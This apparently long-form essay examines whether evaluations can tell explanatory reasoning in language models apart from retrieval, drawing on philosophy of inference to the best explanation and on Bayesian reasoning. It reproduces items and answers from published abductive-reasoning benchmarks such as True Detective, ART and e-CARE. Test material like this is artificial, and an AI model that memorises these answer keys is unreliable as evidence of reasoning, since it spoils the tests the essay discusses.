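# Can evaluations tell explanatory reasoning in language models apart from retrieval?

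## Explanatory reasoning, retrieval and what a test score can show

Explanatory reasoning is reasoning from observations to a hypothesis that would account for them. Doctors use it to diagnose illnesses, mechanics to trace faults, and scientists to propose theories. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often give the right explanation when someone describes a case to them. A model may do this by comparing several candidate explanations against the evidence, or by reproducing an answer that appeared, in the same or similar words, in its training text. The difference matters most for cases that nobody has explained yet, because there is no answer to reproduce.

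### Language models, benchmarks and abduction

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the stages in which developers train one. In pre-training, an algorithm adjusts the weights on an immense quantity of text so that the network gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. In post-training, developers refine the model with further examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. The pre-training text comes from across the internet, so it includes a large share of the explanations people have ever written down, along with many exam questions and their answers.

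A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, and a model's score is the share it gets right. Many benchmark descriptions use the word "reasoning", but Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that the reported result is usually only answer accuracy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice.

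The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) coined the term "abduction" for the step from a puzzling fact to a hypothesis. His best-known account of it runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone observes a surprising fact, C.
2. If A were true, C would be a matter of course.
3. So there is some reason to suspect A.

Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958 that the hypothesis A already appears in the second line of Peirce's schema, so the schema cannot be how anyone first thinks of A (reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*). *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of abductive reasoning in language models, distinguishes coming up with an explanation, which it calls hypothesis generation, from judging one, which it calls hypothesis selection. Inference to the best explanation (IBE), which Gilbert Harman named in 1965 and Peter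 Lipton later developed, means accepting a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than its available rivals. On that definition, a system that produces a correct explanation without comparing it with any rival has not performed IBE.

### One puzzle and five ways to answer it

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, discuss a car that will not start on a cold morning. A slightly fuller version makes a usable test question:

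> A car that ran well yesterday will not start on a freezing morning. Turning the key produces only a click. The headlights are dim even before the driver turns the key. The fuel gauge reads half full. Which is the most likely cause: (a) thickened engine oil, (b) a flat battery, (c) an empty tank, (d) a failed starter motor?

The answer is (b), and a model could reach it in at least five ways.

Verbatim recall is the crudest form of retrieval. The question and its answer key were on a website that became part of the training data, and the model completes the text from memory. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models the first 40% of each of 30 popular riddles and asked for the rest. The models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. This shows that models have stored text they can draw on, but not that any particular answer came from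 it.

A near copy of a test question in the training data helps a model almost as much as an exact copy. The data might not include this car, but it might include a van on a frosty driveway with the same click and dim lamps, and a forum reply blaming the battery. Researchers call such an item a semantic duplicate if its wording differs from the test question's but a model can still learn the solution from it.

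A model can also answer from a familiar pattern without relying on any single source. Thousands of texts mention cars, cold mornings and batteries together, and a model that has learned this association will answer "battery" to almost any question of this type. It would give the same answer even if the headlights were bright, which would make a failed starter motor the better explanation.

A surface cue is a feature of the wording or format that predicts the right answer but has no bearing on what explains what. If the person who wrote the quiz tends to put the right answer at (b), or to word it more carefully than the others, a model can score well without seeing the observations. Models also take a related shortcut in arithmetic. According to the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026), they often treat a calculation as an unordered collection of numbers and operations, as if 7 − 3 equalled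 3 − 7.

Comparing the rival explanations works differently. Thick oil makes an engine hard to turn but doesn't dim the headlights. An empty tank conflicts with the gauge and wouldn't stop the starter from spinning the engine. A failed starter explains the click but not the dim lights. A flat battery explains both, and the cold helps explain why it failed this morning and not the day before. So (b) is chosen because it fits the evidence better than the other three.

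A marker gives the same point for all five routes. Strictly, only the verbatim and near-copy routes are retrieval, because in these the model produces an answer from a stored match to the problem. The familiar pattern and the surface cue are looser shortcuts, but they also involve no comparison of explanations. They may be the more common problem. *MemoReason* (2026), a benchmark built to detect the effects of memory on reasoning, tested whether models skip the intermediate steps and recall a memorized response, and found that such direct recall is not the dominant memorization bias in recent models.

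### Memorization, comprehension and reasoning

Nwadike and colleagues divide the same range of abilities into memorization, comprehension and reasoning. Memorization is the near-exact reproduction of a token sequence the model has seen, and it typically survives only small changes of wording. Their example is a question asking for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. Nobody could work out the answer, "appeal to ignorance", without having met the term. Comprehension is association between tokens that still holds when the text is paraphrased. In their example, a question asks where Sammy might go to find people, and the link between "people" and "populated" is enough to pick the option "populated areas". Reasoning is a search in which the system moves from the concepts in the question to those in the answer through intermediate steps, using what it has found so far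 to choose the next step and decide when to stop.

The division is useful, chiefly because it makes explicit that three kinds of process can produce the same score, but it fits explanatory reasoning less well. One problem is the word "deductive". Nwadike and colleagues say that memorization and comprehension lack a "deductive search process", and they draw on Descartes, for whom deduction yields what follows necessarily from known premises. But a flat battery does not follow necessarily from a click and dim lights, since someone may have fitted faulty headlights the day before. A search through candidate explanations could satisfy their formal definition, but they hold that a process limited to a fixed number of steps cannot count as search. Checking four causes against three observations always takes twelve checks, and it would be odd to deny that a mechanic who made them had reasoned.

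Nwadike and colleagues also classify questions, when they should classify answers. One of their examples of reasoning comes from LogiQA, a public set of logic questions, and asks for the flaw in a study of an education programme for young children. They hold that neither memorization nor comprehension alone could answer it, but a model that had LogiQA in its training data could easily answer it from memory. They also print a question from ReClor, another public set, as an example of comprehension, and elsewhere list ReClor among the benchmarks that call for multi-step search. This is consistent if ReClor contains both sorts of question, but then the label "reasoning benchmark" shows little about what any particular question requires.

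Their treatment of contamination, the presence of test items or equivalent material in the training data, needs similar caution. They write that contamination can "collapse" a test of reasoning into a test of something weaker. A model that has seen three school mathematics problems may have to reason about the fourth, whereas one that has seen 10,000 may handle the next by something like muscle memory. But the second model may also have learned the method, as pupils are meant to do from exercises, so exposure to similar problems doesn't by itself show that the model answered without reasoning.

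The scheme is also too coarse for the car puzzle. It would put the near copy, the familiar pattern and the surface cue all under comprehension, but a tester needs different precautions against each. If the right answer is always (b), rewriting the scenario won't fix that, and a model can still rely on the association between cold cars and batteries after the options are shuffled.

### Why background knowledge is allowed

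A fair test of explanatory reasoning need not exclude memory entirely, because such reasoning depends on remembered facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) describes Tim and Harry, who ended their friendship after a terrible row. Someone then sees them jogging together, and the natural conclusion is that they have made up. But if we also know that they are former business partners who still have money matters to discuss, that conclusion no longer looks safe, even though the sighting is the same.

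Philosophers who disagree about IBE tend to agree that it depends on background knowledge. Norton (2016), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, doubts that explanation has any special power to support a hypothesis, and argues that the support comes from background facts about the particular case. Lange (2020), in *Putting explanation back into "inference to the best explanation"*, defends a real role for explanatory quality. But he thinks that what makes an explanation good varies from case to case, and that we use the explanations we have already found for other facts to learn what to expect. On either view, a reasoner without background knowledge would have no basis for comparing hypotheses.

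Recalling an explanation is therefore different from recalling the facts and theories used to build it. In the car puzzle, the facts include that one battery feeds both the starter and the headlights, that cold weakens batteries and that oil thickens as it cools. A model may recall all of these from its training data and still have to work out which cause fits. The discovery of Neptune is a larger example. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier knew Newton's theory of gravitation and knew that Uranus strayed from the orbit the theory predicted. Both were already in print, but Adams and Leverrier themselves proposed that an unseen eighth planet was pulling Uranus off course.

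The line between explanatory reasoning and retrieval is sometimes blurry. A mechanic with thirty years' experience may say "battery" before the customer has finished describing the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that abduction is sometimes so routine that it goes unnoticed, so a quick answer doesn't prove that no reasoning took place. A better sign is whether the answer still depends on the evidence. A good mechanic will change the diagnosis on learning that the headlights are bright.

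### Why neither the training method nor a fixed test settles the matter

Some writers think that the way models are made already answers the question. Floridi and colleagues argue that language models generate text from learned associations and perform no abductive inference. Human writing is full of people weighing explanations, so a system trained to continue it will produce passages that appear to do the same. When a chatbot lists two reasons why a car might not start and then says the battery is more likely, on their account it is using a conversational move it has learned, without judging between the two explanations.

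This is a sound warning about appearances. Training rewards text that resembles good explanation, so the resemblance alone is weak evidence of how the text was produced. The stronger claim, that the model is only making associations, also assumes that a network trained to predict tokens could not learn to compare hypotheses as a way of predicting well. The training objective does not establish this, because it determines what the weights are adjusted towards but not what computation they end up carrying out. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) argues that step-by-step reasoning can emerge from next-token prediction alone if the training data has a certain structure, roughly one in which short sequences overlap and so link into longer chains. Whether a given model compares explanations on a given problem therefore has to be investigated.

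An argument from 1981 limits what testing a model can show about how it produces its answers. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine for passing the Turing test, in which a judge converses by teletype with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell them apart. A team of programmers lists every sensible conversation that two parties could type in an hour. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. It does the same after every remark. The machine's replies are always sensible, but Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any wit it displays belongs to the programmers. He compares it to a chess player who faces two grandmasters at once and relays each one's moves to the other.

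An obvious objection is that the machine would have to store too many conversations, some 10<sup>1500</sup> by Block's own rough figures, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine need only be logically possible, because his target is a definition of intelligence in terms of behaviour. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, still disputes his argument, holding that the machine lacks intelligence because of the nature of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes.

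The dispute hardly matters for benchmarks, because a table of answers to a thousand fixed questions needs only a thousand rows and is easy to store. Anyone with the answer key can build a device that scores 100% without explaining anything. The objection about size is still useful for designing tests, since a plain lookup table fails if the tester draws questions unpredictably from a set too large to store. But a language model can also apply a stored answer to similar cases, so a large supply of questions does less to rule out retrieval from near copies or familiar patterns.

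### From a score to a probability

Psychologists met this problem long before computer scientists did. They use the word "construct" for a quantity, such as personality or reasoning ability, that can't be measured directly the way height can, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) singles out "reasoning" as the sort of abstract ability for which construct validity is a pressing concern. A benchmark of car puzzles might be a valid measure of how often a model names the right fault but a poor measure of whether it compares possible faults.

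A score can still be evidence about the process, and Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives its strength. Suppose for the moment that a model either reasons or retrieves, and count the looser shortcuts as retrieval. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{reasoning}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{retrieval}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{reasoning})}{P(\text{retrieval})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{reasoning})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{retrieval})}$$

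The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. It compares how often a reasoner would pass with how often a retriever would.

A reasoner might pass a published quiz with probability 0.9 and a retriever with probability 0.8, a ratio of 1.125. For someone who starts at even odds, a pass raises the probability that the model reasoned to only about 53%. On a harder quiz with unfamiliar cases, the pass probabilities might be 0.7 for a reasoner and 0.1 for a retriever, a ratio of 7. From the same starting point, a pass raises the probability to about 88%. Passing the harder quiz is therefore better evidence of reasoning, even though a reasoner is less likely to pass it. A sceptic who starts at 10%, perhaps persuaded by Floridi and colleagues, moves to about 11% after a pass on the published quiz and 44% after a pass on the harder one.

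The ratios from several questions can be multiplied only if the passes are independent given the route the model used. Ten such passes at 1.125 each multiply to about 3.2, which would take even odds to a probability of 0.76. With retrieval, though, the passes are often not independent. If one question from a quiz leaked into the training data, the rest probably did too, and the tenth pass then adds very little to the first. Lowering the retriever's pass rate is usually more effective than adding questions. Testers cannot observe that rate directly, so they have to estimate it, for instance by running the quiz with the observations removed.

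Real models may also mix reasoning and retrieval. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* describes a spectrum of mechanisms, with models composing precise steps on well-structured tasks and falling back on pattern recognition when the next step is ambiguous. If a model compares explanations on some questions and retrieves answers on the rest, an evaluation should estimate the share of questions on which it reasons, rather than classify the model as doing one or the other. On the published quiz, the expected score rises from 80% to 90% as that share goes from zero to one. With 100 questions, chance alone moves a score in that range by about seven points either way, so the score is almost no help in estimating the share. On the harder quiz, the expected score rises from 10% to 70%, and a score of 40% would give an estimate of about a half, give or take a sixth.

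A single answer can also mix retrieval with explanatory reasoning. A model may recall "flat battery" because cold cars and batteries appear together in its training data, then check that idea and the other three against the dim headlights. Although it generated the hypothesis by recall, its selection still meets the definition of IBE because it accepted the explanation for beating its rivals. A quiz that records only the letter (b) cannot distinguish this answer from one given without the check.

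## What philosophical accounts of inference to the best explanation require of a test

Before testing whether a model compares explanations, a tester has to decide how a model that does so would behave differently from one that doesn't. Philosophers of science have studied the same question about people since the 1960s. They disagree about what makes one explanation better than another and about how much belief the comparison justifies. Some of these disagreements affect how a tester should score an answer.

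### Harman's comparison and Lipton's two stages

Harman's 1965 paper made comparison central to inference to the best explanation. *Abductive Reasoning in Science* (Dellsén 2024) contrasts this kind of inference with the older hypothetico-deductive model, on which a theory gains support whenever an observable consequence deduced from it turns out to be correct. For example, a burning object goes out in a vacuum. Lavoisier's theory that burning substances combine with oxygen implies this, but so does the older theory that they release a substance called phlogiston into the air, since a vacuum has no air to receive it. The model therefore gives both theories the same support. Harman's requirement that a hypothesis explain the evidence better than its rivals can break such ties. He suggested judging a hypothesis by how simple and plausible it is, how much it explains and how far it is tailored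 to fit the facts, but he declined to say more about how these considerations work.

Harman also did not explain where the rival hypotheses come from. In a book first published in 1991, Lipton divided the inference into two stages, generating the hypotheses and then choosing among them. On his account, explanatory considerations guide both.

Lipton also distinguished the likeliest explanation from the loveliest. The likeliest is the one the evidence best supports, and the loveliest is the one that would give the most understanding if it were true. His example comes from Molière, whose doctor explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to cause sleep. This is almost certainly true but explains almost nothing. An account of how opium acts on the nervous system would be lovelier but also riskier, because it makes more claims that could be false.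 Lipton proposed that people use loveliness as a guide to likeliness. A language model can easily produce explanations like the doctor's, such as "the car has a fault in its starting system", and a marker who checks only whether an answer is true has to accept them.

But loveliness is hard to measure, and Dellsén prefers a list of explanatory virtues. He borrows an example from Elliott about why we can see very distant stars. The standard explanation is that the universe is about 13.8 billion years old and light travels at a constant speed. A creationist alternative is that the universe is under 10,000 years old and light used to travel much faster. Either would make the starlight fully intelligible if true, so Elliott thinks they offer equal understanding. But the standard explanation fits the rest of what we know and doesn't need a changing speed of light adjusted to match the observations.

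### The best of a bad lot

Bas van Fraassen pointed out in 1989 that we can rank only the hypotheses somebody has thought of, so the winner "may well be the best of a bad lot". For example, Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann each defended a false theory of heredity in the nineteenth century, and the chromosome theory arrived only in the early twentieth. Even a perfect judge of explanations would have picked a false theory if the three earlier ones were the only options.

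Lipton replied that ranking explanations and generating them are hard to separate. Anyone who ranks explanations reliably must draw on background theories that are mostly true, and people reached those theories through earlier inferences of the same kind. So a reliable judge must also be fairly good at generating true hypotheses. Dellsén answers that people can rank well relative to the background they accept, even if that background is false. Geologists once ranked Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift below the theory that continents stay put, partly because the geophysics of the day implied that continents could not move as fast as Wegener's theory required. By the late 1950s the geophysics had changed, and good judges reversed the ranking. A tester who wants to know how well a model compares explanations should therefore judge its ranking against the information it had, because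 a wrong answer may still be well reasoned.

Another reply is to complete the list of candidates by adding "none of the above". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why this rarely helps. If the candidates are Einstein's special relativity and Lorentz's ether theory, for example, the added hypothesis is that both are false. That hypothesis makes no definite predictions, so nobody can say how well it explains anything.

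Alan Musgrave and Lipton instead changed the rule, so that the best explanation must also be good enough. Dellsén objects that scientists who accepted a theory and later dropped it for a better one presumably thought the first one was good enough too. Theo Kuipers weakened the conclusion to the claim that the best explanation is closer to the truth than its rivals. That claim is safe, but it would not be enough for governments, which act on the theory that human activity is warming the climate because they take the theory to be almost certainly true.

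Dellsén's own proposal, "explanatory consolidation", is that a hypothesis should be accepted gradually, as evidence accumulates and as people try and fail to find a better alternative. When several good rivals remain, he suggests accepting only what they agree on. For example, four leading explanations of the origin of life each begin with a different nucleic acid (RNA, PNA, TNA or GNA), so one can be more confident that life began with some nucleic acid than that it began with RNA. A multiple-choice question with one correct answer cannot give credit for that conclusion.

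### Bayes' rule with and without a bonus

The accounts so far end in accepting a hypothesis. Bayesians work with degrees of confidence. Suppose that exactly one of the hypotheses H<sub>1</sub>, …, H<sub>n</sub> is true and that someone then learns the evidence E. For several hypotheses, Bayes' rule takes this form:

$$P_{\text{new}}(H_j)=\frac{P(H_j)\,P(E\mid H_j)}{\sum_{k}P(H_k)\,P(E\mid H_k)}$$

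Explanation does not appear in the formula. Igor Douven's version adds it as a bonus:

$$P_{\text{new}}(H_j)=\frac{P(H_j)\,P(E\mid H_j)+f(H_j)}{\sum_{k}\left[P(H_k)\,P(E\mid H_k)+f(H_k)\right]}$$

Here f equals a fixed positive number b for the hypothesis that best explains E, and zero for the others.

Consider a car that won't start and whose dashboard clock has reset to midnight. A loose battery cable explains both facts neatly, because it cuts the power completely. A flat battery is a commoner fault but often keeps enough charge to run a clock. A failed starter motor would leave the clock alone, so the reset would be a coincidence. With made-up probabilities and a bonus of 0.05 for the loose cable, the two rules give these results:

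| Fault | Probability before | Chance of the evidence if this is the fault | Product | Bayes' rule | Douven's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat battery | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 51% | 45% |
| Loose cable | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 43% | 50% |
| Failed starter | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 6% | 5% |

Bayes' rule ranks the flat battery first, while Douven's rule ranks the loose cable first. Van Fraassen argued that a rule like Douven's is irrational because someone who follows it will accept a series of bets that each seem fair to them at the time but together guarantee a loss. Douven answers that such betting situations are rare and that the bonus may be worth the risk. In his computer simulations, agents tossed a coin repeatedly to find out how biased it was. Those using the bonus became confident of the true bias much sooner, but they also became confident of false ones more often. Dellsén doubts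 that the advantage carries over to science, where collecting more evidence may take months of fieldwork and scientists who favour a false hypothesis early on could keep favouring it for a long time.

A tester doesn't have to settle this dispute. The rules disagree only when the hypotheses are closely matched, so the tester can choose cases in which both rules rank the same hypothesis first. A marker who accepted only one answer in the clock case would be grading the model on its theory of confirmation.

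William Roche and Elliott Sober deny that explanation adds any evidence at all. Let X be the fact that H would explain E. They claim that

$$P(H\mid E\ \&\ X)=P(H\mid E)$$

If a garage's records show that 43% of cars with these symptoms have a loose cable, then learning that a loose cable would explain the symptoms shouldn't raise anyone's estimate above 43%. Dellsén reports several replies. Nevin Climenhaga disputes the equation, even for Roche and Sober's own case study. Kevin McCain and Ted Poston argue that explanation affects how resistant a probability is to change when new evidence comes in, even if it leaves the probability itself unchanged. Dellsén adds that many explanationists can accept the equation, because on their view explanatory quality already helped to determine P(H | E).

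This last answer is the most useful for testing. A mechanic seldom has such records, so she thinks through what a loose cable would do and estimates how likely it is to reset a clock. If a question supplies every frequency, a model can solve it by arithmetic. A test of explanatory reasoning must therefore leave some probabilities for the model to work out.

Dellsén sorts current theories by how they relate explanation to probability. On inferential accounts, such as Harman's and Lipton's, the reasoner ends by accepting a hypothesis. On probabilistic accounts the reasoner only adjusts degrees of confidence. Some of these use explanatory quality to set the starting probabilities, while others hold that a preference for good explanations emerges from ordinary probabilities without help. The car puzzle from the previous section shows how it can emerge. Suppose that a failed starter (S) and a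 flat battery (B) are equally probable at first and explain the click equally well. Then the battery comes out ahead exactly when

$$P(\text{dim lights}\mid S\ \&\ \text{click})<P(\text{dim lights}\mid B\ \&\ \text{click})$$

When a car clicks but won't start, dim lights favor a weak battery over a failed starter, because a failed starter gives no reason to expect dim lights. A second click would hardly help decide between the two, since after the first click both hypotheses predict another. Test questions with different kinds of clues therefore distinguish good explanations from poor ones better than questions with many similar clues.

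Dellsén favours a hybrid account, in which inference to the best explanation is a rule of thumb for people who can't do the full calculation. He cites Samir Okasha's example of a doctor who examines an injured child. She prefers a torn ligament to a pulled muscle as the explanation because she judges that it is more common at that age and fits the symptoms better. Her reasoning follows Bayes' rule without using numbers, but she can conclude only that a torn ligament is the more probable of the two. Its absolute probability also depends on every other hypothesis, including those nobody has formulated. The percentages in the clock case add up to 100 only because the example assumes that there is no fourth possible fault.

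### Six requirements

Salimi and colleagues conclude that researchers still lack a widely adopted framework for defining and measuring abduction, and benchmarks are not sensitive enough to its two stages. The philosophical accounts suggest six things to look for, though not every account supports all six.

| Requirement | Where it comes from | What a tester could look for in the car puzzle |
|---|---|---|
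| Generation: the model produces candidates | Lipton's first stage; Peirce | It proposes a flat battery without a list of options |
| Comparison: it weighs rivals against each other | Harman; Lipton's second stage; Dellsén | It becomes less sure of the battery when a strong rival joins the list |
| Explanatory quality: its preference follows how well a hypothesis explains, not how familiar it is | Harman's considerations; Lipton's loveliness; Douven's bonus | It rejects the familiar answer when the headlights are bright |
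| Revision: it changes its mind on new evidence | Bayes' rule; Douven's rule; the Stanford entry on abduction | It moves away from the battery on learning that a fresh one made no difference |
| Withholding: it accepts nothing when every candidate is poor | Van Fraassen's objection; Musgrave; Lipton | It says that none of the options fits |
| Prediction: it draws new consequences from what it accepts | The hypothetico-deductive model; Dellsén's consolidation | It predicts that jump leads would start the engine |

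Generating candidate explanations has the least philosophical support, because Harman ignored it and Carl Hempel held that there could be no rational rules for it. Testers still have a practical reason to include it. Multiple-choice questions skip this step, the first of Lipton's stages, by supplying the candidates, and a model that picks well from four options might never have generated the right one on its own.

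Nearly everyone agrees that inference to the best explanation requires comparing rival explanations, and a tester can check for this without looking inside the model. Suppose a model is asked why a car with dim lights only clicks when someone tries to start it on a cold morning, and the options include a dead battery and a failed starter. The tester then replaces the failed starter with a corroded battery terminal, which would also explain both the click and the dim lights. A model that compares explanations should now be less confident in the dead battery, even though nothing about the battery has changed. If the model only associates cold mornings with batteries, its confidence need not change.

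The requirement that a model's preference follow explanatory quality needs careful wording, because familiarity is sometimes good evidence. Flat batteries are common on cold mornings, and under Bayes' rule common causes should start with a higher probability. A model would be wrong to treat the number of texts that mention a cause as a measure of how often the cause occurs, or to let either outweigh the evidence at hand. A question can separate familiarity from the evidence by stating an unusual fact, such as that the owner fitted a new battery yesterday. Roche and Sober would drop the word "explanatory" from the requirement, but they could still agree that the preference should follow how probable each hypothesis makes the evidence. A test built on that narrower version would satisfy both sides.

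Testers also shouldn't treat a virtue such as simplicity as always pointing to the truth. The biologist Francis Crick warned that parsimony "can be a very dangerous implement in biology", and Dellsén concludes that how much simplicity counts depends on the subject. If the simplest option were always the right one in a test, a model could use simplicity as a surface cue. Using human answers as the answer key is risky too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments by Tania Lombrozo in which people greatly overrated the probability of simpler explanations. But it also cites a study by Douven in which people who gave more weight to explanatory considerations tended to be more accurate.

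Under Bayes' rule, a new fact should change a model's confidence in its hypotheses only if some of them make the fact more probable than others do. The colour of the car is equally probable under every hypothesis, so it should change nothing. A model that changes its diagnosis whenever someone adds a sentence is responding to the addition itself rather than to what it implies, so a test of revision needs irrelevant additions as well as relevant ones.

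Testing whether a model can withhold judgment requires questions whose options don't include the right answer, mixed in with ordinary ones so that a model can't score well by always declining. The marking should allow for partial commitment. An answer that ranks the battery first but calls all four options poor would satisfy Kuipers's comparative rule and meet van Fraassen's objection.

Prediction has the weakest case for being on the list, because none of the accounts of inference to the best explanation discussed here makes it part of the inference itself, and a doctor can diagnose well without forecasting anything. It is still useful for exposing empty explanations. "The battery is flat" implies that jump leads should start the engine and brighten the lights, while "the starter has failed" implies that they won't. "A fault in the starting system" implies neither. The hypothesis of an eighth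 planet, which turned out to be Neptune, is a major example of an explanation that made a prediction, since it gave astronomers something to look for.

### Do models meet the requirements?

The philosopher Paul Thagard, who has built computer models of reasoning for more than forty years, proposed a set of benchmarks in *Can ChatGPT Make Explanatory Inferences?* (2024). He found that ChatGPT makes both creative and evaluative inferences in many domains, although only with words and images. He rejects claims that such systems are incapable of explanation, understanding or causal reasoning. This was a change of mind for Thagard, who says in *AI Boom or Doom?* (2026) that he was quickly proved wrong after judging in 2021 that AI would probably need centuries to fill the gaps in its abilities.

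Thagard defines explanatory inference as the creation and evaluation of hypotheses that provide explanations. Creation corresponds to generation, and evaluation to comparison and explanatory quality. His definition does not mention withholding an explanation or making predictions, so a system could meet it and still offer a confident explanation for everything. Even if a model evaluates hypotheses well, that alone does not show whether it preferred one because it fit the evidence or because it was familiar.

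The later book contains an argument that could fill this gap. Thagard writes that crediting ChatGPT with a lot of knowledge explains why it is so good at answering questions. This is an inference to the best explanation, with the model's behaviour as the evidence, so it has to be compared with rival explanations. Retrieval isn't much of a rival to knowledge, because a system that reliably retrieves facts might reasonably count as knowing them, but it is the main rival to explanatory inference. The same argument would support crediting a model with explanatory inference only if retrieval explained its answers less well, and a test has to establish that.

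Floridi and colleagues take the opposite view. They grant that models seem to propose plausible hypotheses (weak abduction) and sometimes to choose the best one (strong abduction), but they hold that models generate candidates without validating them. They expect a model to settle on a common diagnosis when an unusual combination of symptoms points to a rare disease, which would be a failure of explanatory quality. They also describe a failure of withholding, "over-abduction", in which the model guesses where a person might ask for more information, because its task is to produce a plausible continuation. Their imagined reply about the car on a cold morning illustrates this better than they point out, because the model names the battery "based on your description" when the user has described only the cold.

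They answer five objections. One is that comparing statistics with abduction is misguided from the start. They reply that they mean only an analogy, though a systematic one. Another is that models lack causal understanding and so cannot even resemble a reasoner. They reply that language contains a lot of information about causes. For example, a model that has read about smoke and fire will name fire as the cause of smoke without having seen either. A third objection is that they are too generous, because many outputs are incoherent. They reply that their analysis concerns capable models, which have become much more coherent.

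The other two objections matter more for testing. The first is that models sometimes beat people on reasoning tasks. Floridi and colleagues reply that the models may have seen many similar examples in training, and that small changes of format can make them fail. This reply can be tested, and it could be false for a given model. The experiments they cite in it used GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. The second objection is that the argument might not apply to newer kinds of system. They reply that GPT-5.1 still works by completing text, even when it writes hidden steps first, and that adding an "abduction engine" would only confirm that the language model needed one. If they treated every success this way, no score could count against them. Their case is stronger when it rests on specific failures such as over-abduction, since those are matters of degree that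 better training might reduce.

One could also hold that explanatory reasoning consists only of behaviour that meets the six requirements. Thagard comes close to this view when he infers from ChatGPT's good responses that it appears to have abundant knowledge, but he also appeals to its internal structure, arguing that its trained network represents things in the world. The hybrid account gives the behavioural view some support. If inference to the best explanation is valuable because it approximates the right probabilities, another process that approximated them equally well would be equally valuable.

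Block's machine is a problem for these requirements because it could meet all six on any fixed list of questions by looking up the answers. A defender can reply that the requirements concern how a system would respond to any change in the evidence or the rival hypotheses, including changes nobody has written down. But a tester can try only some of those changes, and whether the results would hold for the rest depends on the process that produced the answers. Floridi and colleagues argue that when a model and a person arrive at the same hypothesis, the process may not matter for its content but perhaps does for its justification. A mechanic who can check the battery with a voltmeter can supply that justification herself, however the model came to suggest the battery.

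## Scores on existing benchmarks and the pull of surface cues

Researchers have published dozens of tests in which a language model chooses or writes an explanation. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani et al., 2026) puts 27 of them into a common format, covering everyday stories, medical cases, server failures and other subjects. The meaning of a score on any of these tests depends on how people wrote the questions and whether a model could answer them correctly without explanatory reasoning.

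### What the tests ask

Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning*, built ART, the first large benchmark for abductive reasoning. Each question gives the beginning and end of a short story and asks what happened in between. For example, Jenny leaves a window slightly open when she goes to work, and comes home to find her house in a mess. In one version of the task, the model picks the more plausible of two hypotheses, such as that a thief broke in. In the other, it writes its own. Some questions require combining the beginning and the end. In one, Carl goes to a shop desperate for flour tortillas and leaves very frustrated. Rude cashiers are a more common cause of frustration in shops than tortillas are, but the right answer is that the shop had only corn tortillas, because Carl wanted flour ones.

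Each question in *e-CARE* (Du, Ding and colleagues, 2022) also offers two options. In one question, Tom holds a copper block in his hand and heats it over a fire, and the options are that his fingers feel burnt immediately or that the block stays the same. A separate task is to give the general fact behind the answer, here that copper conducts heat well. The question about Tom asks for an effect, so it tests prediction from a known cause. Du and colleagues decided at random whether each question would ask for a cause or an effect, so a score on the whole set mixes the two kinds of question.

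UNcommonsense gives the model a situation and an unlikely outcome, and the model must write an explanation that connects the two. In an invented example of the same kind, a student revises for months, fails the exam and celebrates. Knowing how exams usually go does little to explain this outcome, so the test is harder to pass on familiarity alone.

True Detective consists of whole detective puzzles. In one, a salesman finds a customer, Louis, stabbed in a department-store fitting room at 11:10. Louis was still alive at 10:36, after Ed had left the fitting room. George was at the till from 10:50 until after 11:00, and Gene never tried anything on. Justin took a sweater into the fitting room at 10:45 and left the department at 11:04 without buying it, so he is the answer. AbductionBench's prompt for this puzzle included a warning that the obvious reading is usually wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna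 called Justin a likely suspect and then answered Ed.

MuSR includes murder mysteries with two suspects. In one that Salimi and colleagues reprint, a dancer is killed with a blowgun dart. Homer owns blowguns and had a motive. Clara also had a motive and access to a blowgun, and a witness saw her near the studio shortly before the death. The model is instructed to name the suspect who had the means, motive and opportunity. It can therefore answer by checking for these three things in each suspect, without assessing how well either story explains the death.

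Clinical benchmarks give a patient's findings and ask for the diagnosis. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), retells a case from a Microsoft study. The patient, who had had a gastric bypass and rarely ate fruit, had suffered months of falls, weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. The diagnosis was scurvy, which a blood test for vitamin C confirmed.

### Choosing an answer without the evidence

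Bhagavatula and colleagues had online workers create the wrong answers by changing up to five words in a right one. If the workers tended to add a "not" or choose gloomier words, a model could learn to spot the edited sentence. Researchers call such surface cues annotation artefacts. *SWAG* (2018), an earlier benchmark of everyday situations, gives length and word preference as typical examples.

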